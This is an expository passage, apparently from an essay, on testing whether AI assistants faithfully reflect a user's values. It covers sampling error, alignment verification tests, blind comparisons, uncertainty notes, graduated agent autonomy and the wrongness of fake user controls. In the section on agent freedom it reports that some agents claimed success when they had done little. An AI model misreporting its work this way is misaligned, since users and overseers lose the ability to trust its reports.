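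The formula also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of those she will meet, and such a sample may include no serious cases. Suppose one message in 200 concerns suspected child abuse. A random test of 20 messages will include no such case about 90% of the time, and a test of 100 will include none 61% of the time. The company should test these cases and report the results separately, because a good average could hide a serious failure. Even 20 matches in 20 child-abuse cases would be consistent with an error rate of up to 14%.

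A company could also raise the score by choosing easy cases. In the dog-recognition study, people trusted an AI more after checking only easy photographs. The nurse could also mislead herself if she rewrites her instructions to fix the seven cases the assistant got wrong and then retests on them. Those cases are no longer held out, so she needs new ones to find out whether the assistant has improved. Her inconsistency also limits how high any AI can score, and repeating the test may not remove the problem, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that people's ratings are inconsistent in systematic ways.

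### Verifying values with very few questions

If 100 cases still leave a wide interval, it would be useful to find a few questions that reveal more than a random sample does. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, tried to design such a "driver's test" for robots. They assumed that the human and the robot each score a situation *x* by adding up the same features, with weights that may differ:

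*R*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*).

Here φ(*x*) lists the features of the situation, and *w* says how much each one counts. A person who prefers one course of action, *A*, to another, *B*, must have weights for which

*w* · (Φ(*A*) − Φ(*B*)) > 0,

where Φ adds up the features over the whole course of action, giving later ones less weight. If the robot prefers *B*, its weights break this condition and it fails. With the right questions, any robot that passes will choose only actions that the person also considers best.

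One example is a robot crossing an island. The person wants it to reach a goal, mildly dislikes extra steps and strongly dislikes it entering the water. The robot's answers to two questions are enough to establish what it will do everywhere on the island. The first is whether it would rather reach the goal than wander over more land, and the second is whether it would rather cross land than water.

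In a driving simulation, the best tests were 100% accurate at telling aligned robots from misaligned ones, and one of these tests needed only six questions. But a computer program with known preferences had supplied the human's answers. In a pilot with real people's preferences, the test was 72% accurate.

The assumptions make such short tests possible. Because the robot always acts to get the highest score by its own weights, one answer reveals how it would behave in many other situations. A tester who can only watch the robot's actions can't guarantee exact alignment, since the robot might act differently the next time it faces the same choice. In response to doubts about the shared features, Brown and colleagues say that a neural network could learn very complex ones and that an approximate match may be good enough. But nobody has a list of features that captures how both a nurse and a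 chatbot judge when to tell a patient's family bad news.

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a robot that infers the goals a person might have from her demonstrations, then checks whether it has seen enough to act well under nearly all of them. A company could use this method to decide when to stop interviewing someone, provided that her real goal is among those the robot considers. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a finite test of behaviour reveals nothing about behaviour outside the tested conditions, so two AIs can get identical results on the test and then act differently elsewhere. For now, users of chatbots need larger samples of realistic cases.

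### Comparing assistants without knowing which is which

The nurse can't tell from a test score whether her interview made any difference. To find out, the company could show her pairs of answers to new questions, one from her assistant and one from the standard version, and ask which is closer to what she would say. She would not know which version gave which answer, so her pride in having shaped one could not affect her choice.

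The 20 people who chatted with Day rated answers blind in a similar way. As a product feature, blind comparison is only a proposal.

An assistant shaped by a stranger's answers would be a useful third option. Participants in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) rated fictitious AI predictions about their own behaviour as valid and personalised. The nurse might likewise feel that an assistant understands her when its answers would please almost any nurse. If she likes the stranger's assistant as much as her own, the interview probably captured little that is specific to her.

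A short comparison can easily miss a real improvement. If she were guessing, she would have only about a 2% chance of picking her own assistant at least 15 times in 20, so 15 is good evidence of a difference. But if she prefers it in 60% of cases, she has only about a one in eight chance of reaching 15. The company would also have to put the answers in the same style, or she might recognise her assistant's by their phrasing. And since the comparison is relative, her assistant could win easily and still match her own decisions only half the time.

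### Telling participants what changed

A company could tell people who took part in a public consultation which proposals it adopted, which it rejected and why. For example, a nurse might read that the honesty rule she proposed is now in the chatbot's principles, and that the chatbot followed it in 83 of 100 test cases. The test result would keep her from judging the chatbot by its written principles alone.

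A company could run the same question with and without a user's personal instructions and show both answers. That would help users judge how much difference their input makes, which the people who sorted emails about hockey and baseball seemed unable to do. For a consultation, the company should report how much the whole group influenced the result, since one person's answers rarely change it.

The evidence on reporting back to participants comes from politics, where Van Dijk and Lefevere found that learning that advice had been rejected made people less willing to accept a decision. A company that reports honestly can therefore lose support, though it can avoid some of that loss by asking only about matters it is prepared to change. A dishonest company could list a few popular proposals it adopted and leave out the rest, so an outside auditor should check the list.

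### Showing where the AI is unsure

A vegetarian who has told her assistant not to suggest meat recipes may later ask it about leather shoes. The assistant could note in its answer that she has never mentioned clothing and that it is extrapolating from what she said about food. Unlike an overall score, such notes would show her which answers to check.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested several ways of introducing an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Each of the 418 British participants judged 15 of its predictions. Beforehand, some saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, and others also learned that slightly blurring or rotating a photograph could greatly change the result. Explaining this weakness was the only introduction that reliably affected how closely people's trust in individual predictions matched the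 AI's performance. Judging the 15 cases did not steadily improve the match, so a company can't assume that users will work out an assistant's limits on their own.

A bare confidence percentage may do less than the specific warning about a known weakness that Ventura and colleagues gave. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the confidence score beside each prediction barely affected trust, while the system's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed mattered more.

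Information about an AI can also reassure people without helping them. In a study by Karny and colleagues, people designed support chatbots, and half of them saw a colourful chart of the traits their instructions would produce. Afterwards, those who saw the chart trusted their chatbots more, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and rated the chart as very helpful. But they revised their instructions no more often than the others and felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. The researchers didn't ask people to predict the traits again, so the chart may have improved their predictions without their noticing.

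When the subject is values, notes about uncertainty are also limited by the AI's own estimate of what it doesn't know. An assistant that has misunderstood the vegetarian's reasons may express no doubt. She may also stop reading the notes if they appear under every answer.

### Asking people who did not take part

A person who helped shape an assistant may be attached to it and read its vague answers generously. Strangers have no such attachment, as an experiment showed when they bid little for origami that other people had folded.

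The nurse could write down her verdict and reasons for each test case, and two strangers could then judge whether the assistant's answer matches them. They would have to set aside whether they agreed with her, since the test is whether the assistant is faithful to her values. For a public consultation, the company could ask a new random sample of the same public to judge held-out cases. That would also show whether the original participants still represented the public after hours of discussion.

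This design is only a proposal. Huang and colleagues hired outside raters, but those raters compared two models with each other, not with the participants' verdicts. Outside judges would add cost, and some people wouldn't want strangers to read how they would handle a dying patient. The choice of judges can also affect the result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing the most inconsistent raters from existing data reversed the majority view of what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A company should therefore choose its judges, and set its rules for excluding any, before it sees the results.

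### Letting people object and revise

No set of test cases will cover everything, and people may change their minds once they see a rule in use. Their acceptance is therefore warranted only if they can have a rule reconsidered. This could be as simple as a button that sends a disputed answer to a person who must reply by a certain date. For a shared chatbot, enough similar objections could trigger a new vote.

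The forecasting experiments offer some support, since people preferred a model they could adjust. But they often adjusted it less than they were allowed to, and a nurse who knows she can object may feel safe without reading closely enough to notice problems.

The number of objections is also a poor measure of fidelity, because people report only the mistakes they notice. A company that treats silence as agreement will overestimate how well its chatbot is doing. Any new vote should go to a random sample of users, so that the people who complain most don't decide the rules for everyone. After any revision, the company should repeat the tests and tell earlier participants if it has dropped a rule they supported. All this takes staff and money, and an objection button that nobody monitors would be worse than none, because it would encourage users to trust a safeguard that doesn't exist.

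### Giving an agent more freedom as it passes tests

An AI agent can send messages, spend money or delete files before its user sees what it plans to do. The user could first have it ask permission for everything, then let it act alone on the kinds of task where tests show that it decides as she would.

How high the score should be depends on what a mistake would cost. If asking her costs *a*, a wrong action costs *L*, and the agent's choice matches hers with probability *p*, acting without asking is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*L* < *a*, or

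*p* > 1 − *a*/*L*.

Suppose the nurse needs one minute to approve a routine message and 20 minutes to fix a bad one. The agent should then send these messages without asking only if it is right more than 95% of the time, and she would need to see 59 matches in a row to be 95% sure that it is. If a mistake were as bad as losing 1,000 minutes, the threshold would be 99.9% and she would need about 3,000 matches in a row. No user will run that test, so the agent should always ask before taking an action where a mistake would be that serious.

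People don't seem to extend an agent's freedom this carefully on their own. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an AI to classify 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer. Users who valued the agent's independence kept giving it more access, including one who was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it.

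The posts also show why constant supervision isn't a good solution. Only 29% of posts about the work of supervising the agent described the user's values as being met, compared with 68% of posts about how well it completed tasks. Users complained about being asked to approve steps they had already approved, and about approval requests that appeared on a screen nobody was watching.

Ma and colleagues propose that agents start with narrow access, which the user can widen, and that an approval remain valid within limits the user sets. They would also let the user write a test in advance for whether a task is complete, because some agents reported success when they had done little. These proposals fit well with making an agent's freedom depend on its tested fidelity, but the researchers didn't test that idea. They drew no conclusions about whether users trusted the agents too much, because Reddit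 posts can't show how reliable an agent was. They also say their data don't show that narrower access would have prevented any incident.

The scheme could fail if the agent passed its tests on simple tasks and then combined those tasks in a harmful way. A user might also widen the agent's access after a few good days without waiting for the test results. When the company replaces the underlying model, the old scores no longer apply, so the agent should go back to asking for approval until it has passed again.

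### Whether honesty costs too much support

A company might object that this testing and warning would put people off. Users might reject a good assistant because they had seen its 4 mistakes in 20, and choose a competitor that promised perfect understanding.

Papenmeier and colleagues found that when an AI that sorted tweets was 97% accurate, adding any explanation, even a truthful one, made people trust it less. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes research in which people made better decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. But overstated confidence can help only if the AI's judgment is more accurate than the user's. When the question is what the user values, the user's own considered judgment is the standard, and trusting the AI more can't make its answer correct.

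A company with a good product has less reason to worry about showing users evidence of its accuracy. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who received feedback sided with the reliable assistant more often than those who received none, and feedback reduced support mainly for the unreliable assistant. But the reliable assistant was always right, and one that agreed with its user in 80% of cases might lose some goodwill. The company could reduce the loss by showing how the standard version did on the same cases. "Yours matched you in 16 cases and the standard one in 12" is honest and gives the user a reason to value the time she spent specifying her values.

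Telling people how limited their influence is need not destroy acceptance either. Lind, Kanfer and Earley's students thought a procedure somewhat fairer when they were heard, even if they knew it was too late to change the result, though less so than when they could still affect it. A company that tries to avoid this loss by hinting at influence it won't grant risks the same reaction as from the people who asked for a fairer share of $20 and got $3.

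### Why placebo controls fail

A slider or questionnaire that does nothing would be the easiest way to try to win support, but it doesn't work very well. The fake popularity slider barely raised satisfaction in the larger experiment. Hsu and colleagues add that trust is fragile once people discover a deception. Facebook, for example, offered a setting that appeared to limit data to friends but kept sharing it with apps those friends used, and a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed.

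A fake control would be wrong even if it worked and nobody found out. Hsu and colleagues compare it with a doctor giving a placebo. The American Medical Association forbids this without the patient's consent, though 76% of people in a 2013 survey thought it acceptable if the doctor was certain it would help. A patient may well want relief more than the truth about a pill, but a nurse who explains when her AI assistant should keep a secret wants it to act on what she said. Feeling consulted doesn't give her that, and she would be unlikely to agree to the deception if told about it beforehand.

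A fake control also gives her no real influence, so her acceptance of the result rests on a lie. That acceptance may lead her to hand over decisions she would otherwise have checked. Sham participation in an experiment is easier to defend because it is brief and the researchers can explain it afterwards. Jones and colleagues, for instance, warned students in advance that the study involved some deception and gave them the correct answers at the end.

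Hsu and colleagues allow rare exceptions. If someone with an eating disorder keeps asking a video site for more dieting clips, they suggest, the site might pretend to comply because she would endorse the deception to protect her health. But the site could refuse openly, and an AI company can do the same. If it won't let users change how its chatbot handles a dangerous subject, it can remove the slider and explain why. Users may be less satisfied, but they will know the company made the decision, and they can object to it.

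The law supports the same conclusion. According to Hsu and colleagues, American rules prohibit practices likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, and European rules prohibit designs that distort people's ability to make free and informed decisions. Hsu and colleagues suggest that auditors ask users how they think a setting works and compare the answers with what it does. An auditor could do the same for a questionnaire on values, and could discover users' false beliefs without access to the model.
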